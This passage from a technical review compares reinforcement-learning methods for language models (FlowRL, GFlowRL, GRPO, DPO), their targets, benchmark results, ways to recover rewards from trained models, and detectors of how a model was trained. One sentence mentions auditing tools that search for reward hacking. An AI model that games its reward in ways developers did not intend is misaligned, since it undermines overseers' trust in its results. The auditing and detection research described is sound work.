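Length normalisation means dividing the log-ratio by the response length, L. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so on responses of up to 8,000 tokens it can become very large, and so can the gradients. When Zhu and colleagues removed length normalisation, the average response grew to 1,827 tokens by step 10, when the gradient norm was 4.6 million, then shrank to 9 tokens by step 50.

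The importance weight w corrects for stale samples. The algorithm generates a large batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. The weight is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The algorithm keeps w within a narrow range around 1 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. When the error is zero, w has no effect because it multiplies zero, but in practice removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%.

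### Accuracy, and a replication that disagrees

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with 16 attempts per question. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% after FlowRL, against 43.3% after PPO, 38.3% after GRPO and 22.7% before training. FlowRL's lead was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 35.6% after FlowRL, 32.5% after GRPO and 32.0% after PPO.

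FlowRL's lead with the 32B model came from three of the six benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, FlowRL scored 80.8% and PPO 69.2%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), PPO scored 26.9% and FlowRL 24.0%. GRPO training lowered the 32B model's score on one benchmark, Minerva, from 27.0% to 19.0%. A better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed the gap with FlowRL.

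FlowRL also came first on three code benchmarks. On problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, it reached a rating of 1549, against 1403 for PPO and 1314 for GRPO.

A separate team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), got the opposite order in *Beyond Normalization* when they ran FlowRL and GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics. FlowRL averaged 27.1% against GRPO's 29.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 36.5% against 37.2% at 7 billion. They used different training problems and capped responses at 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that FlowRL's advantage in accuracy depends on the setup.

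### What the loss requires at zero error

If the error is zero for every response, then

log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = L · ( r̂(y)/τ − log Z )

For the tilted reference distribution, the right-hand side would be r(y)/τ − log Z. FlowRL replaces the reward with the normalised reward and multiplies everything by the length.

Group normalisation makes the gap between right and wrong answers depend on how many of the eight responses happen to be right:

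| Right answers in the group | r̂ if right | r̂ if wrong | Gap | Gap divided by τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.0 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.3 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.0 | 45 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – | – |

Even without the length factor, training to zero error would multiply the odds of a right answer by e³⁰ on one prompt and e⁴⁵ on another. An observer who assumed the same slope on every prompt, as the tilted law prescribes, would reject a perfectly trained FlowRL model. Even for a single prompt, FlowRL has no fixed target distribution, because the slope changes during training. As the model goes from one right answer in eight to four and then seven, the gap falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and rises back to 3.0. The gap also varies by chance, since a model that is right half the time gets exactly four right in only 27% of groups.

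Length normalisation changes the relative probabilities of equally good solutions when their lengths differ. All correct solutions in a group have the same r̂, so the bracket in the zero-error formula has the same value, k, for each of them. Training therefore multiplies the probability of a correct solution of length L by e^(kL).

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. It gives a 500-token solution A in 13.3% of attempts and a 1,000-token solution B in 6.7%, and its other answers are all wrong. If four of eight responses are right, the bracket for wrong answers is k − 30, so a 500-token wrong answer becomes about e^15,000 times less likely and effectively disappears. The probabilities of A and B must then sum to 1, so e^(500k) = 3. A's probability triples to 40%, and B's rises ninefold to 60%. B is now 1.5 times as likely as A, although it was half as likely under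 the reference model and both solutions have full reward.

The probability that wrong answers lose must go to right ones, so k is positive whenever the reference model sometimes fails. The target therefore always favours longer correct solutions, most strongly on hard problems. If the reference model solved the problem only 1% of the time and still gave A twice the probability of B, the target would make B about eight times as likely as A.

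The training curves fit this prediction. By step 100 of a 7B run, FlowRL's responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and GRPO's about 1,200. Longer reasoning can also raise accuracy, so the curves alone aren't enough to establish that the loss caused the difference. But if FlowRL pushes models towards long solutions, the 3,072-token cap in the runs by Kim and colleagues would have hurt FlowRL more than it hurt GRPO.

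Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep length normalisation in *GFlowRL*, a later method. They acknowledge the distortion but call it mild. They point out that if all responses have the same length L, the zero-error policy is an ordinary tilted reference distribution with its temperature divided by L. Only differences in length distort the ratios, and they say these differences are modest among responses to the same reasoning problem.

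The argument holds when the difference in length is small and the problem is easy. If B is only 10% longer than A and the reference model is right 20% of the time, the ratio of A to B falls from 2 to 1.71. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.28, and an observer would need only a few hundred samples to detect the change.

Dividing the temperature by the response length L makes it very small. Liu and colleagues use τ = 0.125, so a response of 1,000 tokens has an effective temperature of 0.000125. In mathematics, where every answer gets a reward of either 0 or 1, this only removes wrong answers more completely. Code can get partial credit for the share of tests it passes. A 1,000-token program that passes nine tests out of ten would be e⁸⁰⁰ times less likely, relative to the reference model, than one of the same length that passes all ten.

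An observer who knows about length normalisation could still test for this kind of training, because all correct solutions to the same prompt should have the same log-ratio per token. For A and B above, the log-ratios are log 3 and log 9, and dividing each by the solution's length gives 0.0022 for both. The test requires exact probabilities and the reference model, and it works only if training came close to zero error.

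### How close the runs came

The values of log Z suggest that FlowRL's training stayed far from zero error. Liu and colleagues replaced the learned log Z with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which they chose to match the values FlowRL's network had learned. In a group with four right answers out of eight, the reward term for a right answer is +15. The log-ratio per token cannot cancel much of it, because even a 1,000-token solution that training has made e¹⁰⁰ times as likely has a log-ratio of only 0.1 per token. Zero error would therefore require log Z to be close to 15. With log Z at 0.5, the error for each right answer is about −14.4.

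The network learns values of log Z near zero because normalised rewards average zero within each group, so a value near zero fits the samples best on average. That value still leaves large errors of opposite sign on right and wrong answers.

With numbers of this size, FlowRL's updates look a lot like GRPO's. The squared loss pushes the log-probability of each response in proportion to

(1/L) · ( r̂(y)/τ − log Z − (1/L)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) )

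Leaving aside clipping and any KL penalty, GRPO's push is r̂(y)/L. In the half-right group, the reward term is 15 and log Z is around 1 or less. The log-ratio term, which would stop equally good answers from drifting apart in probability, is perhaps 0.1, less than a hundredth of the reward term. The factor of 15 makes little difference by itself, because the optimiser rescales large gradients. This algebra doesn't explain FlowRL's lead over GRPO in the original runs. Other parts of the recipe may be responsible, since at 7 billion parameters removing the importance weights alone lowered accuracy by almost three times that lead.

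At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with random noise for log Z averaged 36.19%, slightly above the 35.63% for FlowRL with its learned network. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network contributes almost nothing.

However, theory predicts this result even for a run that is approaching its target. When a model trains on its own samples with the plain trajectory balance loss, adding the same number to the bracket for every response leaves the average gradient unchanged, so log Z only affects how noisy the updates are. This is no longer exact with length normalisation, and a positive log Z then also pushes the model towards longer responses. The test therefore shows that the run didn't need the learned network, but not whether the policy was approaching the target.

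At 32 billion parameters, the noise did lower the average score, from 48.39% to 44.73%, although the AIME 2024 score rose from 24.0% to 30.4%. Zhu and colleagues had also found the network essential in their own tests. Setting log Z to a constant cut the AIME 2024 score from 15.4% to 7.5%, and removing it cut the score to 9.8%.

These results are hard to reconcile. Before clipping, random noise with mean 0.5 produces the same average update as a constant 0.5, so noise shouldn't do much better than a well-chosen constant. Either the constants in those tests were badly chosen or results vary a lot between runs.

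Kim and colleagues give more direct evidence of what the network learns. Their method, PACED-RL, uses rewards of 0 and 1, and its reference is the policy at the start of each update instead of the original model. They show that if an update moves the policy only slightly, the best-fitting value of τ·log Z is the model's current accuracy on the prompt. They use the network's output to choose problems that the model gets right about half the time.

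For such a problem, at the τ = 0.05 used in the runs, the true value of τ·log Z is 0.965, and reaching the target would take a KL divergence of 9.3 from the starting policy. The average divergence in the runs stayed below 0.08. The network had learned the average reward, 0.5, instead of 0.965, and the policy had moved only a tiny part of the way to its target. These small shifts also accumulate as the reference moves, so no single τ describes the finished model.

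This also explains why Liu and colleagues could replace FlowRL's network with noise. Group normalisation had already subtracted the average reward, which is the main thing the network could have learned.

### GFlowRL

Liu and colleagues replace the network with an average over the group of responses that training has already generated:

log Z ≈ average of ( r(y)/τ − log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) )

Here π is the policy that generated the responses. When π is the tilted reference distribution, this quantity equals log Z for every response, so without length normalisation the method has the same target as trajectory balance. The algorithm treats the estimate as a constant when it computes gradients.

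The published formula uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the loss divides that log-ratio by the response length, L. If all responses have the same length, the formula and the loss can both reach zero error only if the policy is identical to the reference model. The estimate should presumably also divide the log-ratio by L.

In training, GFlowRL was far more stable than FlowRL. In a public log of a 421-step FlowRL run, 55 steps had gradient norms above a million, while GFlowRL's norms averaged 0.07. It also trained models of up to 235 billion parameters that activate only part of the network for each token, on which FlowRL never converged. The average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks are:

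| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02 | 22.68 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.25 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.19 | 44.73 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 50.42 |

Some of GFlowRL's five-point gain over FlowRL at 7 billion parameters may come from differences in training and test settings. The GFlowRL paper's figures for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL match those of Zhu and colleagues on every benchmark, and the two papers share two authors. Zhu's team trained on eight responses per prompt, while the settings listed for GFlowRL include 16 responses per prompt, a filter on training problems, and different sampling settings for the tests.

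GFlowRL also clips the error. It computes the bracket for the policy that wrote the response and limits the result to between −ε_low and +ε_high before squaring it. Liu and colleagues note that this doesn't move the zero-error solution, because the error there is within the limits. But training may never reach that solution. Their list of settings gives 0.2 and 0.28 for limits with these names. If the loss uses those values, then with τ = 0.125 and 16 responses per prompt, every response in a group with both right and wrong answers starts outside the limits, with an error of at least 0.5 in size, or 4 if half the answers are right.

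When the error exceeds the limit, the update depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the log-ratio. Results at different temperatures are consistent with this. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.067 changed the slope of the target fifteenfold, but average accuracy in shorter runs stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%.

In the most direct test of calibration in either paper, Liu and colleagues used a non-language target with three separate peaks in a 100-dimensional space and compared plots of what each method had learned. After 500 steps, about as long as a typical reasoning run, GRPO had concentrated on one peak, while GFlowRL covered several. Samples from FlowRL, and from FlowRL with random log Z, were spread almost evenly and missed the peaks, which shows that samples can look diverse even when they miss the target completely.

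### Diversity is not proportionality

In both papers, a language model read 16 attempts at each AIME problem and rated their variety from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 of the 16 use essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means that no approach appears more than three times.

| Judged diversity | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.31 | 2.28 | – |
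| Liu and colleagues | 1.21 | 1.15 | 2.64 | 3.93 |

Human raters in the study by Zhu and colleagues ranked the methods in the same order, giving FlowRL 2.45, PPO 1.67 and GRPO 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 3. The large difference between FlowRL and the two reward-maximising methods therefore doesn't seem to be a quirk of one judge.

A model that matches its target perfectly could still score 1. Suppose the reference model uses the same approach in 90% of its attempts at a problem, and every approach is equally likely to succeed and produces solutions of the same length. The tilted reference distribution keeps that 90% share, so at least 14 of 16 attempts will usually use that approach. A model that scored 5 on the problem would be far from the target. To interpret the scores we need the starting model's score, which neither paper reports. If GFlowRL's 3.93 is higher than the starting model's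 score, training has added variety that the tilted reference distribution doesn't have.

The judges rated wrong attempts as well as right ones. Less than a quarter of FlowRL's AIME attempts were correct at either model size, so most of the variety the judges saw was among wrong attempts. Calibration concerns how a model divides probability among right answers, and between right and wrong ones. A model can earn a high diversity score by failing in many different ways, and that score would not show whether it is calibrated in either respect.

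Many teams use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as a substitute for diversity. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The formula for pass@k depends on the model only through q, the total probability of all correct solutions. A model that always gives the same correct proof and one that divides its attempts among a hundred correct proofs both have a pass@k of 100%.

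Pass@k, averaged over a benchmark, measures how evenly success is spread across problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@8 is 99.6% and the second's is still 50%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@k. These studies show that trained models no longer solve some problems the base model could occasionally solve, but they don't measure how often a trained model uses each correct solution to the problems it still solves.

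FlowRL's code results show that the two measures need not agree. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, FlowRL scored 18.8 points higher with 16 attempts than with one, rising from 37.4% to 56.3%. GRPO gained 19.6 points and PPO gained 19.4. FlowRL had the highest scores, but it gained no more from extra attempts than GRPO and PPO, the methods that supposedly collapse. Kim and colleagues also use pass@k to measure diversity. On AIME problems, PACED-RL's pass@k was up to 14.2% higher than GRPO's and up to 9.1% higher than FlowRL's in relative terms, but pass@k doesn't measure calibration either.

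A real calibration test would need little extra work. FlowRL and GFlowRL both compute the log-ratio and the reward of every response during training. A team could plot the log-ratio, divided by length, against the reward for a few hundred problems and check whether correct solutions to the same problem have similar log-ratios. The average squared error at the end of training would also show how far the policy was from its target.

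### Runs with other divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues use a much simpler target, the reference model's distribution restricted to correct proofs, with no normalisation by group or length. Its partition function is the share of the reference model's attempts that are correct, so they can estimate it by sampling.

To approach this target p, they use the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Each sampled response gets a weight of

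( p(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum that keeps rare responses from dominating. In the three-answer example the target is (0.667, 0.333, 0). If the policy has collapsed to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the weights before the cap are:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | 32.3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 4.8 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.42 | −1 |

At α = 0, B gets a very large push whenever it appears. As α approaches 1, the pushes on A and B both approach zero while the push on C stays at −1. This limit is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness. α therefore determines how strongly training corrects the split between correct answers, but it doesn't change the target.

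They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a proof-checking language. Low values of α gave the best coverage (pass@256) of any method they compared, and high values gave the best pass@1. This trade-off between coverage and precision arises because trained models miss the target in different ways, and because the test theorems differ from the training ones. The target itself gives only correct proofs for every theorem the reference model can ever prove, so its pass@1 and pass@256 would be equal. Like the GPT-2 experiments, the benchmark shows which errors remain after training with each divergence, but it doesn't measure how often the model uses each of the correct proofs.

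Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, trains with only a divergence term on easy problems and only the reward on harder ones. A perfectly trained model would therefore have log-ratios of zero on the easy problems. On the harder ones, the loss doesn't determine how the model divides probability among correct answers, so the model could keep its variety and do well on pass@k without following any reward-proportional law there.

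## Attempts to read the reward back from a trained model

The FlowRL and GFlowRL papers don't report how closely log-ratios followed rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) provides better evidence. It trains on pairs of better and worse responses and puts the log-ratio into the loss, so if the theory works anywhere in practice, it should work there. Other researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from finished models, including some trained only by imitation.

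### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

DPO assumes that human judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward and people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the reward gap is 1, people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

Rearranging the formula for the tilted reference distribution gives

r(y) = τ·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + τ·log Z

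The first term is the implicit reward. The second cancels between responses to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the judgements without knowing Z. If y₁ is the preferred response,

loss = −log σ( τ·log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − τ·log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) )

In the three-answer example with τ = 0.5, suppose 73% of people prefer A to C. The average loss over their judgements is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds C's by 2, the same gap as in the tilted reference distribution. If every judgement in the data favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

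The Z term doesn't cancel between responses to different prompts. In the example, τ·log Z is 0.955, so A has an implicit reward of only 0.045 although its reward is 1. On a harder question that the reference model gets right 20% of the time, a right answer has an implicit reward of 0.59. Both answers earn the same reward, but training has to raise the second one's probability much more. *Reward Auditor* (2025) therefore drops Z only when comparing responses to the same prompt. When the reference model is missing, the paper sets π₀(y) to 1 for every response. In the example, this would put A's reward 0.35 above B's, because the reference model's preference for A would count as part of the reward.

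Every policy has an implicit reward, but *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this reward changes with the weights during training, so the formula for it doesn't show that the policy is maximising any fixed reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether the implicit reward matches the preferences behind the training data.

### Whether preference-trained models rank responses correctly

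The simplest check is whether a model gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to a range of open models and preference datasets, using 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

A low score could still be consistent with the theory, because the target keeps the reference model's own preferences. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out the score that perfect training would give. If a share α of people prefer y₁, the ideal policy satisfies

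π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/τ)

When 80% of people prefer y₁ and τ = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the ratio of y₁'s probability to the rejected response's by 4¹⁰, about a million. If the reference model made the rejected response e⁵⁰ times as likely as y₁, which can happen with responses of several hundred tokens, even the ideal policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

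The team computed ideal scores for AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters' judgements, over a range of values of τ:

| Model | Measured score | Ideal score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90–100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91–100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67–100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91–100% |

Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability and may explain why the measured scores are below half. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the scores only to 53–54%. The gap is large at every τ the team tried. However, AlpacaFarm's raters may not share the preferences that these models' developers used in training, which could explain some of the gap.

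Chen and colleagues removed that doubt by also training models themselves. They ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, using judgements about helpful and harmless replies. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. But the gap in implicit reward had grown steadily in the right direction, except on pairs where the model lost a correct ranking it had started with.

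The paper's theory explains how both can happen. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference model. The ranking becomes correct only when the DPO loss on that pair falls to −log σ(τc). With τ = 0.1, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31 if c is 10, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Someone who looked only at the trained model's probabilities would think it had learned little, even though its log-ratios would show that training had moved it in the right direction.

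Chen and colleagues conclude that training ended far from its optimum. That is plausible, but one judgement per pair isn't enough to determine α, so nobody can calculate how many of these rankings perfect training would have corrected.

GPT-4 also judged the quality of the model's own responses during DPO training. At first, judged quality rose along with ranking accuracy on the stored pairs. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but judged quality fell. A close match between log-ratios and rewards on a fixed list of responses therefore doesn't guarantee a close match on the responses the model writes.

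### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. They trained both kinds from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets. They then tested which response in a pair each model scored higher, using held-out pairs from its training dataset and pairs from five other datasets.

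On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. It was also less accurate when only the prompts changed or only the model that wrote the responses changed.

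The difference also affected further training. A DPO model initially won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4. Two more rounds of training with an explicit reward model raised its win rate to 13.9%, while two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to implicit reward models' sensitivity to wording. They wrote four replies agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had lowered the implicit reward of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

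The explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of the whole reply, which is similar for replies with similar meanings. The implicit reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. For example, if "yes" becomes more likely as the first word of a reply, other possible first words, such as "certainly", become less likely.

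Larger experiments with six models gave a more mixed result:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
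| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better when a model trained on chat judged mathematics and code. It failed most clearly on mathematics from another dataset, where it did hardly better than guessing.

These results weaken the test for preserved ratios. Under the tilted reference distribution, two wordings of an equally good answer should have the same log-ratio. A DPO-trained model can violate this for any wording missing from its training pairs, because the loss is computed only on those pairs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out that the pairs need not come from the reference model. Methods that train on the model's own samples cover more wordings and might do better, but Razin and colleagues didn't test them.

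Log-ratios can also contain a reward that does not show up in samples. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. To produce a reward gap of δ, training only has to change the probability ratio between right and wrong responses by a factor of e^(δ/τ). If that factor is 22,000 and the reference model produces a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model still produces one only about once in 45 million.

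### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods work from a model's outputs without computing log-ratios. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried one on models whose reward they knew. They used PPO to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that classifier.

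One method pairs non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original model. It fits a linear function of the original model's internal activations so that the non-toxic output in each pair scores higher, penalising reversed pairs more heavily. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

The recovered reward also worked as a training signal. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to about 22.2% with either reward.

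However, each pair sets non-toxic text against toxic text, so a function fitted to separate them will learn about toxicity wherever the text came from. A model fine-tuned on polite comments would supply the same kind of pairs. When the PPO training had gone badly, the reward recovered for the 70-million-parameter model did no better than chance. This shows that the method needs clearly different outputs, but not that it can distinguish reward training from imitation.

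The method doesn't determine the size of the reward either. One run produced 60 reward functions, one per pass through the data. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as useful because a developer can choose among several plausible readings. But to test calibration, we need the sizes of reward differences. The team had the true reward and both models, so plotting log-ratios against that reward would have tested the theory more directly.

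*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures this ambiguity by starting with a broad probability distribution over possible rewards and updating it on pairs of better and worse outputs. If the final distribution is still wide, many rewards fit the same behaviour. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward as a separate network and searches that network for features linked to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. Like the identifiability theorems, both methods assume that some reward explains the model's behaviour.

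### Extracting a reward from imitation

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that next-token prediction alone also gives a model a recoverable reward. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Inverse reinforcement learning describes an agent in the same way, with each action's score equal to its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow.

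One version of inverse reinforcement learning searches for the scores that make the training examples most likely. Next-token prediction has the same objective, so its logits are a solution. Subtracting the value of the next position from a token's logit gives that token's reward. When we add up these rewards along a response, the values at intermediate positions cancel. With a temperature of 1, this leaves

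reward(y) = log π(y) + a constant for the prompt

The recovered reward is the model's own log-probability, up to a constant. The model that imitated 100 people gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so their rewards are −0.69, −1.61 and −1.20. The wrong answer C gets a higher reward than the right answer B because more people gave it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this interpretation assumes the training text comes from near-optimal experts. When that assumption fails, the recovered reward measures how common a response is.

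The reward still performed well on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, where it chose the better response 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best explicit reward model in the comparison. But the team extracted it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this score how much imitation alone contributes.

The recovered reward also changes with the instructions. The same model chose correctly on 76.9% of academic pairs when the team asked for academic answers, but on only 30.4% of those pairs when they asked for entertainment. A reward recovered under one instruction may therefore reflect the instruction more than the training.

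Li, Xu and colleagues then trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own recovered reward and raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The tilted formula may explain the gain. If the reward is log π₀(y), the target is proportional to π₀(y)^(1+1/τ), a sharper version of the original distribution. For the imitator of the 100 people at τ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.05 and 0.17. Accuracy rises because the most common answer was right, even though B becomes rarer. Some of the gain may also come from cleaner endings, since in an example from the paper the original model rambled after failing to solve a problem.

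Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of imitation in *Beyond Imitation*. They took four pretrained models with no instruction tuning, fine-tuned each on 100,000 example responses, and saved a copy of it halfway through. Each token's implicit reward was its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy, which served as the reference model.

With GPT-4o as the judge, models trained by reinforcement learning on this reward beat their fine-tuned starting points in all 12 comparisons (four models on three benchmarks), with win rates from 55.2% to 66.8%. When the team used the final model's log-probability alone as the reward, the new models lost 11 of the 12. Log-probabilities are never positive, so longer responses lose more reward, and the halfway copy corrects for this. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that raw log-probability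 is also biased towards trivial text, and it too uses a comparison of two models instead.

Researchers can therefore recover a useful reward from a model trained only by imitation, so recovering one isn't evidence of reward training. Imitation could still have passed on a reward indirectly, because the example responses included text by other language models, which may have been trained on rewards.

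### Designing a matched comparison

The six main studies need different kinds of access, and none compares the same starting model after imitation, reward maximisation and reward-proportional training:

| Study | What the method needs | Imitation-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Exact probabilities; for the ideal scores, also the reference model and shares of raters | Yes, for ranking only |
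| Lin and colleagues | Exact probabilities from the model and its reference | No |
| Razin and colleagues | The same | No |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Samples from both models, the original model's activations and toxicity labels | No |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Exact probabilities from one model | No |
| Li, Vu and colleagues | Exact probabilities at two stages of training | Studies imitation, with no reward-trained counterpart |

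As a control, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses alone. Ranking accuracy hardly rose, as they expected, because those models never saw which responses people had rejected. They didn't compare these models' log-ratios with those of DPO models.

Earlier experiments cover other parts of the comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained FlowRL, PPO and GRPO from the same models, and PosteriorBench compares flow-network, f-divergence and supervised training towards the same target. A full comparison would give every method the same reference model, prompts and reward. The reward should depend only on the final answer, so researchers can count answers, and have at least three levels, so they can check for a straight line.

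Fine-tuning the reference model on its own unfiltered answers would change almost nothing, because the target is the reference model itself. A comparison on "the same data" therefore needs two imitation-trained models. One would learn from human answers to the same prompts. The other would learn from the reference model's answers resampled in proportion to exp(r/τ), which gives it the same target as reward-proportional training. It would also help to run reward maximisation with and without a KL penalty, since the penalised version shares that target.

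If every method worked as the theory predicts, the results would be:

| Training | Slope of log-ratio against reward | Two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | No common slope across prompts | Ratio moves towards the human one |
| Imitation of resampled answers | 1/τ | Ratio stays the same |
| Reward maximisation, no penalty | No fixed value; grows as training continues | Ratio drifts, often differently in each run |
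| Reward maximisation, KL penalty | 1/τ | Ratio stays the same |
| Reward-proportional | 1/τ | Ratio stays the same |

Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, because a single unpenalised run could keep the original ratio by chance. The researchers should compare models at equal average reward, since log-ratios grow as a model moves away from its reference. They should also measure log-ratios on a fixed list that includes rare answers and paraphrases, where Razin and colleagues found the largest failures.

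The most informative comparison would be between the model trained to imitate resampled answers and the model trained to sample in proportion to reward. Both have the same target distribution, so a detector could tell them apart only if one training method introduced a consistent error that the other did not, such as producing long correct answers too often.

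## Tests that detect reinforcement learning from a model's outputs or internals

Most existing detectors are designed for the narrower task of membership inference, which means determining whether particular problems were in a model's training data. Developers care about this because a benchmark score means little if the model trained on the benchmark. A detector scores each problem, and its AUC is the chance that a random problem from the training data scores higher than a random problem from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

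A detector with a high AUC can distinguish problems a model trained on from those it didn't. This is evidence of the training method only if the same detector fails on models trained in other ways.

### Why likelihood reveals imitation

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of particular texts, so a detector can look for texts to which the model assigns unusually high probability. One standard score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives a text's tokens high probabilities. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because a text the model has learned should contain few tokens with very low probability. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, does not directly raise the probability of a stored solution.

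Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same model and data. They mixed 64 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark into the training of Qwen2-7B and held back 64 others. They then used the model's loss on each problem's written solution to separate the trained problems from the held-back ones. The AUC was 0.49 before training, 0.66 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after two. After a matched amount of GRPO training, with a reward for the right final answer and a small bonus for formatting, it was still 0.49.

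GRPO raised the loss on the written solutions to the 64 training problems by 0.56 per token, which made each token about 1.75 times less likely on average. But the loss rose by almost exactly the same amount on the held-back problems, so it didn't help to separate the two sets.

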